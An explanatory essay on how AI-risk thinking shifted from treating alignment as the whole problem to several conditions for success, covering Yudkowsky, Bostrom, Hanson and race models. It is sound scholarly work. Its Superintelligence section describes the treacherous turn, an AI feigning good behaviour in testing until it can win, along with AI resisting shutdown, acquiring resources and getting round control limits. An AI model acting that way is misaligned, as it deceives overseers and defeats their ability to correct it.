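# How thinking about AI risk moved from alignment alone to several conditions for success

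## What it means to call alignment the whole problem

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. A highly capable system can still fail at this. For example, training might teach it to score well on its makers' chosen measure while neglecting what they cared about. In the early 2000s, a few writers began to argue that future AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and most of them saw alignment as the problem that everything else depended on. They thought the future would probably go well if the first vastly superhuman system had the right goals, and that little else would matter if it didn't. From about 2017, a second field, AI governance, developed alongside alignment research, and by the mid-2020s many authors were listing several things that all have to go right. Some people still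 hold the older view, including some who have worked on the subject longer than almost anyone.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, though definitions vary slightly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit, reserves the word for AI that can "substantially surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities", such as economic, scientific and military ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, measures superintelligence against large human organisations, but adds that even a system beyond that level need not be omnipotent. The comparison with organisations matters because states and companies hold most of the power in the world today. A machine that could outthink any single scientist but not a well-run laboratory would be a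 smaller threat than one that could outthink both.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction is the clearest example, but humanity could also survive and lose its potential, say by falling permanently under the control of machines. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023), a survey of the field, warns that people often confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. The word "potential" is also open to interpretation, so a peaceful and comfortable world that never becomes a tenth as good as it might have been is a catastrophe on some readings and a decent result on others.

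AI governance is the study and design of the norms, institutions and policies under which people build and use AI, including laws, treaties and the rules that companies set for themselves. It overlaps with alignment. Ji and colleagues count governance as one of the four areas of alignment research, because somebody has to gather evidence about whether systems are aligned and then act on it. Much of the disagreement among later authors is about whether governance is needed for anything besides supporting alignment.

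For most of this period, the people debating AI risk belonged to one fairly small community. By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky concluded only in the next few years that aligning such a system would be a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research to that. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history, gives the founding mission as building *safe* advanced AI, so the accounts differ on how early the concern about safety arose. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the subject an academic home. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, brought donors and recruits. According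 to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, arguments about AI risk had shifted millions of dollars and many people's careers.

AI companies came later, several with mission statements about benefiting humanity, and governments followed. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on international cooperation. The same month, MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2023), presented its perspective in a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI.

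### Three claims behind one slogan

A valid passport is a necessary condition for boarding an international flight: without one, the traveller stays behind. It is not a sufficient condition, since a traveller with a passport and no ticket stays behind too. To call alignment the whole problem is to make both kinds of claim about it. Without alignment, a world with superintelligence in it goes badly; with alignment, it goes well. The *alignment-first view* is this claim with an "almost" attached, and Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence could settle the future by itself is the best-known reason for holding it. The *multi-condition view* usually keeps the necessity and denies the sufficiency. (Even the necessity has a proviso. Nobody needs to align a superintelligence that nobody builds.)

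Titles such as *Alignment is not all you need* sound like a plain denial of sufficiency. In practice at least three claims travel under that kind of slogan:

- **(a)** Politics matters because it decides whether alignment gets done.
- **(b)** A good outcome needs further things even if alignment succeeds.
- **(c)** Catastrophe can come from AI without any misaligned system.

Claim (a) is compatible with the alignment-first view. In the flight analogy, it is like worrying about a strike at the passport office, which matters to the traveller but adds nothing to the list of things to show at the gate. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* is a clear example. MIRI sees no quick fix for misaligned superintelligence and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could correctly identify an adequate solution. It concludes that the world should delay superintelligence for a long time,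 which would probably require a globally coordinated ban. This is a very large political demand, yet MIRI wants development to stop only "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes that sentence as evidence that even the fiercest critics of AI development think of alignment as something to solve once, after which work can safely resume. That seems right about how the demand is structured, but MIRI can set a condition for restarting without believing that nothing could go wrong afterwards.

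Another argument for claim (a) is based on competition. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) describes an argument that companies or nations that slow down to align their systems lose out to rivals that don't. On this argument, competition needs to be restrained because misaligned systems would otherwise end up with most of the world's resources. So a researcher who gives up mathematics for lobbying may still have the same view of what the problem is.

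Claim (b) does contradict the alignment-first view. In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Ajeya Cotra defines perfect alignment to mean only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which can be foolish or narrow. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future*, first presented at a Stanford conference in April 2023, examines in more detail what a system might be aligned to. This could be task preferences, which means doing the job in hand as the user would like. It could also be human values, or idealised values, which are roughly what people would care about after much better reflection than they have done so far.

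The paper predicts that AI will be aligned with task preferences by default, because these are easier to train for and companies will pay for systems that automate their tasks. People can supply examples of a good poem and rate the machine's attempts, but nobody knows how to do the same for "create a just and equitable society". The result would be obedient and useful AI, and people would still have to decide what to do about issues such as the suffering of wild animals or the treatment of digital minds.

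How much this weakens the alignment-first view depends on which values its defenders want AI to be aligned with. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose position the same paper summarises, thinks that a superintelligence aligned with humanity's *idealised* values would guarantee a future with at least 95% of its potential value. If alignment means this, it is sufficient almost by definition, and the hard part is getting anyone to aim for it. Ngo's 2019 list also includes a worry, which he credits to the researcher Wei Dai, that perhaps no human, however altruistic, has values that would stay acceptable over the enormous spans of time an AI could carry them forward. Ngo later stopped classifying this as an AI safety problem, but the worry could still be sound.

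Claim (c) is about disaster, whereas (b) is about falling short of a good future. Ngo states (c) directly in the list, writing that misuse might be catastrophic even if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans on almost all cognitive tasks) always carries out our intentions as well as it can. People could use such a system to invent weapons faster than they learn to restrain themselves, or to run a totalitarian state with constant surveillance and enforcement.

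By the 2020s, the general idea that some AI risks involve no misalignment was common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote following a mandate from the Bletchley summit, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control over AI comes under malfunctions, and none of the risks under the other two headings requires a system with the wrong goals. But many of those risks, such as fraud or the loss of entry-level jobs, are far from existential, so listing them does not establish (c).

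Großmann tries to close that gap with an argument about interaction. In one example, a small hacking group would normally give up on an unfamiliar target, but an aligned assistant explains the architecture and helps to read the logs. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they make the attack feasible. Großmann also cites experiments by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of the AI company Anthropic. Organisations made up of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models did, but did worse on ethical criteria. These results are suggestive, but Großmann concedes that no such study has first shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, and a lower ethics score is far less serious than a catastrophe. To the objection that alignment was only ever meant to prevent catastrophes, Großmann replies that in a complex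 society nobody can reliably tell in advance which small changes will grow into one. If that is right, it is a reason not to rule out (c), but it doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

Claims (b) and (c) overlap and are easy to confuse. Claim (c) implies (b), because if a catastrophe can happen even when every system is aligned, then alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Claim (b) implies (c) only if a mediocre future counts as a catastrophe, which depends on how broadly one interprets "potential".

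Both claims also depend on a fairly narrow meaning of "alignment". In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alignment can refer to the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. A system that faithfully helps a dictator is aligned with its user and misaligned with nearly everyone else. Someone who adopts the society-wide meaning will call this an alignment failure, and can do the same for every other bad outcome, which leaves no examples of (c). Großmann objects to this habit with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its makers wished. If transformers later did severe harm to society, the old system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences. With alignment defined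 this broadly, "alignment is enough" is true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to work on.

### Conditions and priorities

Even when people agree on what the words mean, they still confuse the question of whether alignment is the only condition for a good outcome with the question of whether it is the best thing to work on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome needs alignment to succeed (chance 0.5), nobody to cause a catastrophe with aligned systems (0.8), and the people in charge to use those systems well (0.9). If success at one doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Now suppose one of the three chances rises by 0.1.

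| Improvement | Chance of a good outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 | 0.072 |
| No catastrophic misuse, 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.045 |
| Good use, 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.400 | 0.040 |

The gain in each row is 0.1 times the product of the other two chances, so the same increase always helps most when applied to the weakest condition. In this example, alignment is the weakest by a wide margin. Even a complete solution to alignment would raise the total only to 0.72, leaving a 0.28 chance that things go wrong for some other reason. A person could accept all of these numbers, spend a whole career on alignment and still consistently hold the multi-condition view.

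The alignment-first view corresponds to a different set of chances. If alignment has a 0.5 chance and the other two conditions have 0.99 each, the overall chance of success is about 0.49. Raising both of the others to 1 would add less than 0.01, while raising alignment to 1 would bring the total to 0.98. Claim (a), that politics decides whether alignment gets done, needs no extra factor with either set of chances, because a treaty that gives alignment research more time works by raising alignment's 0.5 chance.

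Priorities can also change when beliefs about the conditions don't. If a step of 0.1 on alignment takes twice as much effort as the same step on any other condition, its gain per unit of effort falls from 0.072 to 0.036, and alignment drops from first place to last. To an observer, someone who moved from alignment to governance for this reason would look the same as someone who had adopted the multi-condition view.

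The weakest assumption in the example is that the chances are independent. An aligned superintelligence might itself prevent misuse and give its owners good advice. Success at alignment would then raise the other chances towards 1 and the total towards 0.5, making alignment nearly sufficient. Estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met allows for this. Carlsmith does so for the opposite outcome, multiplying the conditional probabilities of six premises that together lead to existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. The result in 2021 was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. Although the report is about misalignment, Carlsmith says that AI could also bring about an existential catastrophe in other ways.

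Effective altruists may have been especially prone to blur the two questions, because they usually ask where the next donation or career would do the most good. "Alignment" can be a sensible answer, but a listener can easily mistake it for a claim that nothing else has to go right.

It is therefore unclear whether people came to believe that success required more conditions, or moved their effort while their beliefs stayed much the same. Participants disagree. Carlsmith saw some drift in the arguments but thought their basic thrust had been "pretty constant", and in the discussion under *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* Dai objected that many of the supposedly newer arguments had been around since the early days. The reasons for the change are also uncertain. In the same discussion, Ngo suggested that newcomers had arrived because of the original arguments and then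 disagreed with them, that some of the original proponents had changed their minds, or that the proponents had been misread or had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others. Ngo doubted that any one of these explained every shift, and events outside the field may also have contributed.

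## The first superintelligence as the decisive event, 2001–2014

The alignment-first view was nearly complete by June 2001, when the Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design document. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that act to benefit people and avoid harming them, however intelligent they become. The last condition rules out safeguards that work only while the machine is limited or misinformed. Yudkowsky thought AI might very quickly improve far past the human level. If such a machine stopped wanting to be friendly, its makers would be too late to correct it.

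Yudkowsky hoped for what he called a Transition Guide, a friendly machine with more influence over the world than any group of humans could have. He guessed that it would turn itself into a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system. The Sysop would let people do almost anything they liked with their own share of matter, but would step in when someone tried to hurt somebody else. Yudkowsky preferred this to a world of many independent AIs, each running a community with its own rules. In such a world, he thought, new AIs would keep appearing, and sooner or later one of them would attack and destroy everyone who lacked impregnable defences. Giving everybody perfect defences might be even worse, because a community could then torture its members and nobody could get in to stop it.

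The Sysop scenario relied for safety on a single power at the top, which most people would see as the danger. Yudkowsky knew how this sounded, but he thought that humans abuse power because evolution shaped them to, and that a mind built from scratch needn't share the tendency. He also refused to make the Sysop a design goal. A friendly AI would have to work out for itself whether a Sysop was a good idea, and might decide that it wasn't.

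Ordinary political worries looked small next to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered the fear that only the rich would benefit by saying that a superintelligent friendly AI "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own", and he floated the idea of offering each living person a six-billionth of the solar system. He used similar reasoning to conclude that friendly AI was the challenge to confront before nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), because a friendly AI could help to contain the dangers of nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI friendly.

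Yudkowsky rejected the two obvious political alternatives, regulating AI and giving it up. He thought regulators would choose whichever rules sounded most reassuring, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and that no court could check whether a programmer had really understood the problem. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged giving up AI altogether, but Yudkowsky thought this would take a unity that humanity didn't have, and that a ban would leave the work to whichever state or faction ignored it.

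Politics was easier to dismiss because Yudkowsky expected safety to take little extra work. He estimated that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort that went into the rest of it, so a careless rival would gain little speed by skipping that part. If so, nobody would need a treaty to stop careless developers from winning. He allowed one exception, a world with so much computing power that people could evolve an AI by brute force. Careless developers would have an advantage there, and humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

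### Handing the question back to humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided the work of giving a superintelligence a goal into three problems: keeping the goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, specifying a goal that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity, and choosing something nice for the AI to do. Yudkowsky thought the second was the hardest. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But people wanted to argue about the third problem, and he found this so distracting that he announced a fee of $10 for 48 hours of speculating about it on a mailing list.

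His own proposal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would call box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew the facts. CEV would make this kind of correction for everyone at once. The AI would model each living person and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up alongside everyone else. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. A strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

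Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was an "initial dynamic", a first procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure humanity would want instead, so the result didn't have to be a permanent government.

Under this scheme, many questions that a constitution normally answers become design choices. For example, everyone alive at the start counts, and their combined volition can then decide whether to include chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considered granting each individual their own wish, but rejected this as a starting point because an AI built on separate individuals could never revise the rules for how they interact. A collective process could still choose individualism later. He also declined to include a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He admitted that without a bill of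 rights, 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, even after extrapolation. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the process off.

Yudkowsky also hoped that CEV would keep the peace. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, his short answer was that they would fail like anyone else and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and that well-meaning academics and companies would probably cause a similar disaster first. He then considered terrorists who were able to solve the technical problem and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask what they would advise an atheist American programmer in the same position to do. "Implement the Qur'an" would be useless advice, because the American would ignore it. The best they could hope for is that the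 American would extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, including Muslims, and by the same logic they should do so themselves.

The argument for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is ingenious, but it persuades only people who already doubt their own values. Yudkowsky excluded anyone who just wants to own the world from it, and said he didn't know whether even the cautious projects would find something to fight over. A government that is sure of its values, or that prefers its own interests, has no reason to accept CEV. CEV treats the politics of the world after superintelligence as a design problem, but it doesn't address the politics of getting there, including who gets to build the machine and switch it on.

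### One project, a majority or everybody

The strategic argument is clearest in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. The chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy fails if even one small group defects. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, to cooperate. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. Which kind can work depends on facts about AI that people can't choose.

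| What unfriendly AI could do | What friendly AI could do | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cause limited damage | Contain the unfriendly minority | Most developers build friendly AI (majoritarian) |
| Destroy humanity, if it is the first past some threshold | Protect humanity from all later AIs, if it is the first past that threshold | One project succeeds before anyone else gets there (local) |
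| Destroy humanity at any time | Neither block an attack nor stop people from building more AIs | Every developer gets it right, forever (unanimous) |

The middle row describes a *first-mover effect*, in which the outcome depends mainly on the make-up of whichever mind first crosses a key threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. The two assumptions in that row make alignment both necessary and sufficient, because everyone dies if the first such AI is unfriendly, while a friendly one can protect everyone from other AIs. Yudkowsky's precedent was *Homo sapiens*, which was only slightly ahead of its cousins but ended up with all the technology. He thought an AI might turn a small lead into overwhelming power by developing nanotechnology, perhaps within a week, which a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience as about 19,000 years.

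On these assumptions, humanity needed to get friendly AI right only once and in one place. Raising a hundred million dollars for such a project would be hard, but much easier than changing politics worldwide. But the project would be technically difficult, since it had to succeed on its first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in capability was likely, but he also argued that failing to prepare for one would be the worse mistake. A plan that assumed slow growth would fail completely if there was a jump, while technical work done to prepare for a jump would still be useful if AI grew slowly. Laws could also help if growth was slow, for instance by requiring developers to report how they keep their systems friendly. This was a softer line on regulation than he had taken in 2001. His argument is persuasive as a case for the research but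 weaker as a case for trying to reach superintelligence first, because rivals can notice such a plan and speed up.

Two years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and competitive advantages. They said this was why the Singularity Institute mainly promoted friendly AI. But they also listed international cooperation and ways to avoid an AI arms race among the research topics worth starting on. So people at the institute had noticed the politics but treated it as secondary. In a 2013 *conversation about MIRI strategy* that Open Philanthropy published, one speaker explained a recent move from strategy research to technical research. The speaker thought that nobody else would do the technical work and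 that some strategic insights would come only from doing it.

### Hanson and the tool company

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated this at length on a blog they shared, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes a whole set improves together because each tool helps improve another. UberTool claims to have found an exceptionally good set of this kind, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can emerge suddenly and more or less take over the world.

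Hanson asked what it would take for a venture capitalist to believe UberTool's pitch. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that by his count no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. An AI project that expects to become dominant by improving itself makes much the same pitch as UberTool.

Yudkowsky answered that AI closes a loop that earlier tools left open, because those tools made human inventors more productive without changing their brains. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) makes the same point, that an AI that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 post summarizing his position, Yudkowsky described a threshold beyond which gains would feed on one another until the AI neared the limits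 of its hardware. This didn't have to happen in a week. Keeping a project secure for two years, he told Hanson, "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". One commenter on the post objected that a mind might be able to improve itself without setting off a cascade.

Hanson also objected on political grounds that Yudkowsky seemed to want "a God to rule over us all". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky replied that this description fit the future he imagined no better than it fit the present, in which everybody ages and dies without having agreed to it. He added that he couldn't program even that future into a friendly AI, because the choice wasn't his. The reply may be fair to CEV as he designed it, but it does little to help an outsider who has to decide beforehand whether to trust the people building the machine.

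Hanson and Yudkowsky both had little evidence about how quickly AI would improve. Hanson was generalising from a few episodes in economic history, none of which involved a mind redesigning itself. Yudkowsky described how such a mind could improve quickly, but he had no example of this happening.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) worked many of these ideas into one long argument. He starts with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Human fate could come to depend on machines in the same way, although humans have the advantage of making the first move.

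The argument begins with the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom expresses the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from human researchers. Past a certain point, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort going into the next one. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on recalcitrance, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that intelligence, *I*, starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.1 per month, and that the system does all the work, which makes optimization power proportional to *I*.

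| Recalcitrance | Growth per month | *I* after 9 months | *I* after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Stays constant | 0.1 × *I* | 2.5 | 37 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | 0.1 × *I*² | 10 | No finite value after month 10 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last row means only that the model breaks down after a burst of very fast growth. All three systems start at the same level and speed, and an observer would struggle to tell them apart in the first few weeks. In these terms, Hanson expected recalcitrance to rise, while Yudkowsky's cascade depends on it staying low for a while. Bostrom argued that it could well be low near the human level. For example, plenty of computing hardware might already be available, and a system that had learned to read could quickly absorb much of what people have written. He therefore thought that a takeoff,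 if it came, would probably be explosive.

A fast takeoff could give the leading project a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will complete it before any rival begins. Bostrom thought an AI with such a lead would probably use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. The term covers a democratic world government as well as rule by a tyrant or a machine.

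What a machine does with that power depends on its goals, and Bostrom argued that intelligence doesn't determine them. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of making paperclips. Some critics accept at least part of this. The economist Caplan (2016), responding to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of that premise too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed with it.

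Very different goals can lead to similar subgoals. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes smarter and acquires resources. People need many of the same resources and might try to switch the machine off. It could therefore kill them just because they were in the way.

The natural safeguard would be to test the system before releasing it. Bostrom's reason for distrusting tests is the *treacherous turn*. Suppose an unfriendly AI is still weak but clever enough to understand its situation. It has every reason to behave well, because otherwise its makers would shut it down, and it can keep behaving well until it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in the laboratory is then what researchers would see from a safe system and from a dangerous one. (Yudkowsky and colleagues had made the same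 point in one sentence in 2010, writing that unsafe AIs might mimic benevolence until they became powerful.)

If all this is right, humanity gets only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map of the book, sets out how this leads to alignment. People can try to control an AI by limiting what it can do or by shaping what it wants. Limits are unreliable against a machine that can see ways around them that its keepers can't, so only shaping its goals has a chance of preventing a takeover.

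Most of these premises could be true in a world with many competing AIs. Machines might have strange goals, seek resources and hide their intentions, but people might still catch the offenders and repair the damage with other machines' help. Decisive strategic advantage is the premise that makes alignment the whole problem. Alignment has to work the first time because nobody can correct a misaligned system that already dominates the world. It also looks sufficient, because an aligned system in the same position could prevent wars, rival AIs and most other disasters. Takeoff speed matters mainly because a fast takeoff makes such an advantage more likely. The argument would still hold if a slow takeoff left one project in charge, but not if a fast one produced two equal rivals.

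The case for sufficiency still has a gap, since the aligned system might serve a dictator. To close the gap, the builders must also choose a goal that is good for everyone, and CEV was a leading candidate, which Bostrom discussed at length. In this period, then, "solving alignment" often covered two achievements: getting the machine to do what its makers intend, and getting its makers to intend something like CEV. (The book also has chapters on competition and strategy, which deal with who gets to try.)

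### Dr Evil and Dr Amoral

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, worried less about who would control the first superintelligence than about whether anyone could. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said they wanted powerful AI to be widely available so that no single owner could dominate everyone else. An interviewer asked whether this would also empower a Dr Evil. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander wrote that if Dr Evil used a superintelligence, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would be more than humanity had any right to expect for anybody at all to have usable control over the first one.

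Alexander thought the real contest was between Dr Good, who tests a system until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't bother and so wins any fair race. The hope was that the smartest researchers would all join Dr Good and build up a lead. Open publication would destroy that lead, since Dr Amoral could download the plans and turn the system on. Yudkowsky had expected in 2001 that carelessness would save little time, but Alexander assumed it would save a lot. Politics therefore matters a great deal in Alexander's essay, but only because it determines whether alignment gets done.

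It makes more sense to read Alexander as ranking the dangers than to take him literally, since a victory for Dr Evil could also be an existential catastrophe if it led to a permanent tyranny. He argues that even a secret Google takeover of the world doesn't belong on the same scale as the likely destruction of the human race.

How much this ranking should affect policy depends on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. If they are almost certain to lose control by default, even a modest reduction in that risk may be worth a higher risk of tyranny. If control turns out to be fairly easy, most of the remaining danger comes from whoever has it. Alexander conceded that if AIs could overtake the US military in a very short time and still remain well behaved, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". So even this blunt version of the alignment-first view relies on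 an estimate of how hard alignment is.

### The plan to get there first

If everything depends on the first superintelligence, an obvious plan is to build a good one first. People doubted this plan early on. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a forum post written when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, asked whether anyone was doing anything about unfriendly AI "besides just rushing to finish Friendly AI". It suggested building another AI, a marginally friendly one whose only goal would be to stop anything from seizing the world's computing resources until CEV was ready.

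In late 2025, the researcher Wei Dai criticised the early AI safety field's plan to race to build a friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. One commenter defended racing, arguing that people can and should try both to ban unfriendly AI and to build a friendly one as fast as possible. The commenter thought that even a nearly ideal result from governance would only provide more time, so the final solution has to come from technical research. By "racing", the commenter meant working with others to solve alignment quickly, whereas OpenAI, in the commenter's view, was competing with its rivals and using methods that couldn't solve the problem.

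A critic replied that even if friendly AI has to come before unfriendly AI, building it needn't be "plan A", the plan that deserves the most resources. Another plan, such as persuading people not to build unfriendly AI, could deserve more. The critic thought OpenAI had also made the mistake of treating building AI as plan A when it drifted from *ensuring* that AI benefits humanity to building the AI itself. The critic accepted that the defender's own research was different, but was harsher about MIRI, which had kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build superintelligence. MIRI planned to end with a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention using AI, which would probably have taken power from some governments. The critic also cited the researcher Andrew Critch's 2022 complaint that two copies of MIRI wouldn't even cooperate with each other.

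The critic seems right about the logic. The first-mover argument implies that the first superintelligence has to be friendly, but not that any particular small group should hurry to build it. A group that openly plans to gain a decisive advantage also gives every government a reason to stop or overtake it. CEV was supposed to remove that motive, but outsiders would have had to take the group's word that it would use CEV. The defender has a point too, since a ban on superintelligence has to either last forever or end with somebody knowing how to build it safely.

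It is much harder to say what an earlier push for governance would have achieved. The critic guessed that more work by MIRI might have led the Future of Life Institute to publish its 2025 statement on superintelligence a year or two earlier, a modest gain. In 2010 the Singularity Institute had a reasonable case that a treaty would be hard to enforce. MIRI now calls for a global ban anyway, perhaps because it has become more pessimistic about alignment rather than because treaties look easier.

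## Races between developers and the start of AI governance research, 2009–2018

The Singularity Institute's main objection to a treaty was that rivals would break it, and some of its people thought the objection deserved proper study. By 2009, several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Enthusiasts for rapid progress had answered that competition between countries would defeat any regulation, as it had defeated some efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined that answer by asking how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

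Shulman and Armstrong (2011) took the comparison with nuclear weapons further. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs between 1945 and 1964, and a country that came years late could still deter the others. In an intelligence explosion, being a few months late might matter far more, because it could leave a country many generations of technology behind. The leading state might even be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. Any state that believed this would have a strong reason to hurry, whether it wanted such power or didn't trust anyone else with it.

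Shulman and Armstrong thought that humanity could very probably avoid an AI accident if it had plenty of time and one careful, centralised effort. A race would encourage dangerous haste, because the winner would get most of the benefits of moving fast while everyone would share the risk of an accident. For example, giving AI systems more computing power would speed up their work, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. The states most optimistic about the risks would also tend to take the lead. The Manhattan Project offered little reassurance that leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe. Its scientists had checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and found this extremely improbable, so leaders never faced that choice.

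A treaty would therefore be worth more for AI than for nuclear weapons, but it would also be harder to enforce. AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines across whole countries. This is partly out of date, since training a leading model now takes a very large and visible data centre. Other states can punish a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be too strong to punish. Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which they could use to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. This resembles the older idea of one actor who gets ahead and then protects everyone.

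They added that a state with a monopoly on the technology might establish itself permanently, perhaps as a totalitarian regime. This could happen without any misaligned system, but they gave it only two sentences and said that accidents deserved special attention because accidents threaten extinction. A reader of their summary presciently asked whether a race between companies deserved consideration too, and mentioned IBM.

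Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, also gave politics a supporting role in a list of open questions he posted in April 2012 (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI risk & opportunity*). He asked how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how to attract more funding, and how to make sure that a team building friendly AI kept its altruistic intentions, which coherent extrapolated volition had left open. He invited readers to say which questions would be easiest to make progress on.

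Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave these subjects more space in 2014. One chapter covers a "multipolar" outcome, in which no single system takes over. If owners can copy machine workers cheaply, wages could fall to the cost of running another copy, and people without capital or support would have nothing to live on. Competition might eventually favour minds that work all the time and enjoy nothing. In a later chapter, on strategy, Bostrom discusses races, argues for international collaboration, and proposes that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He saw that things could go badly without a machine takeover, but in the book these possibilities are mostly complications to an argument about controlling one machine.

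### How a race makes the winner less safe

The book's discussion of races draws on a small mathematical model that Shulman and Armstrong first announced in 2011. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

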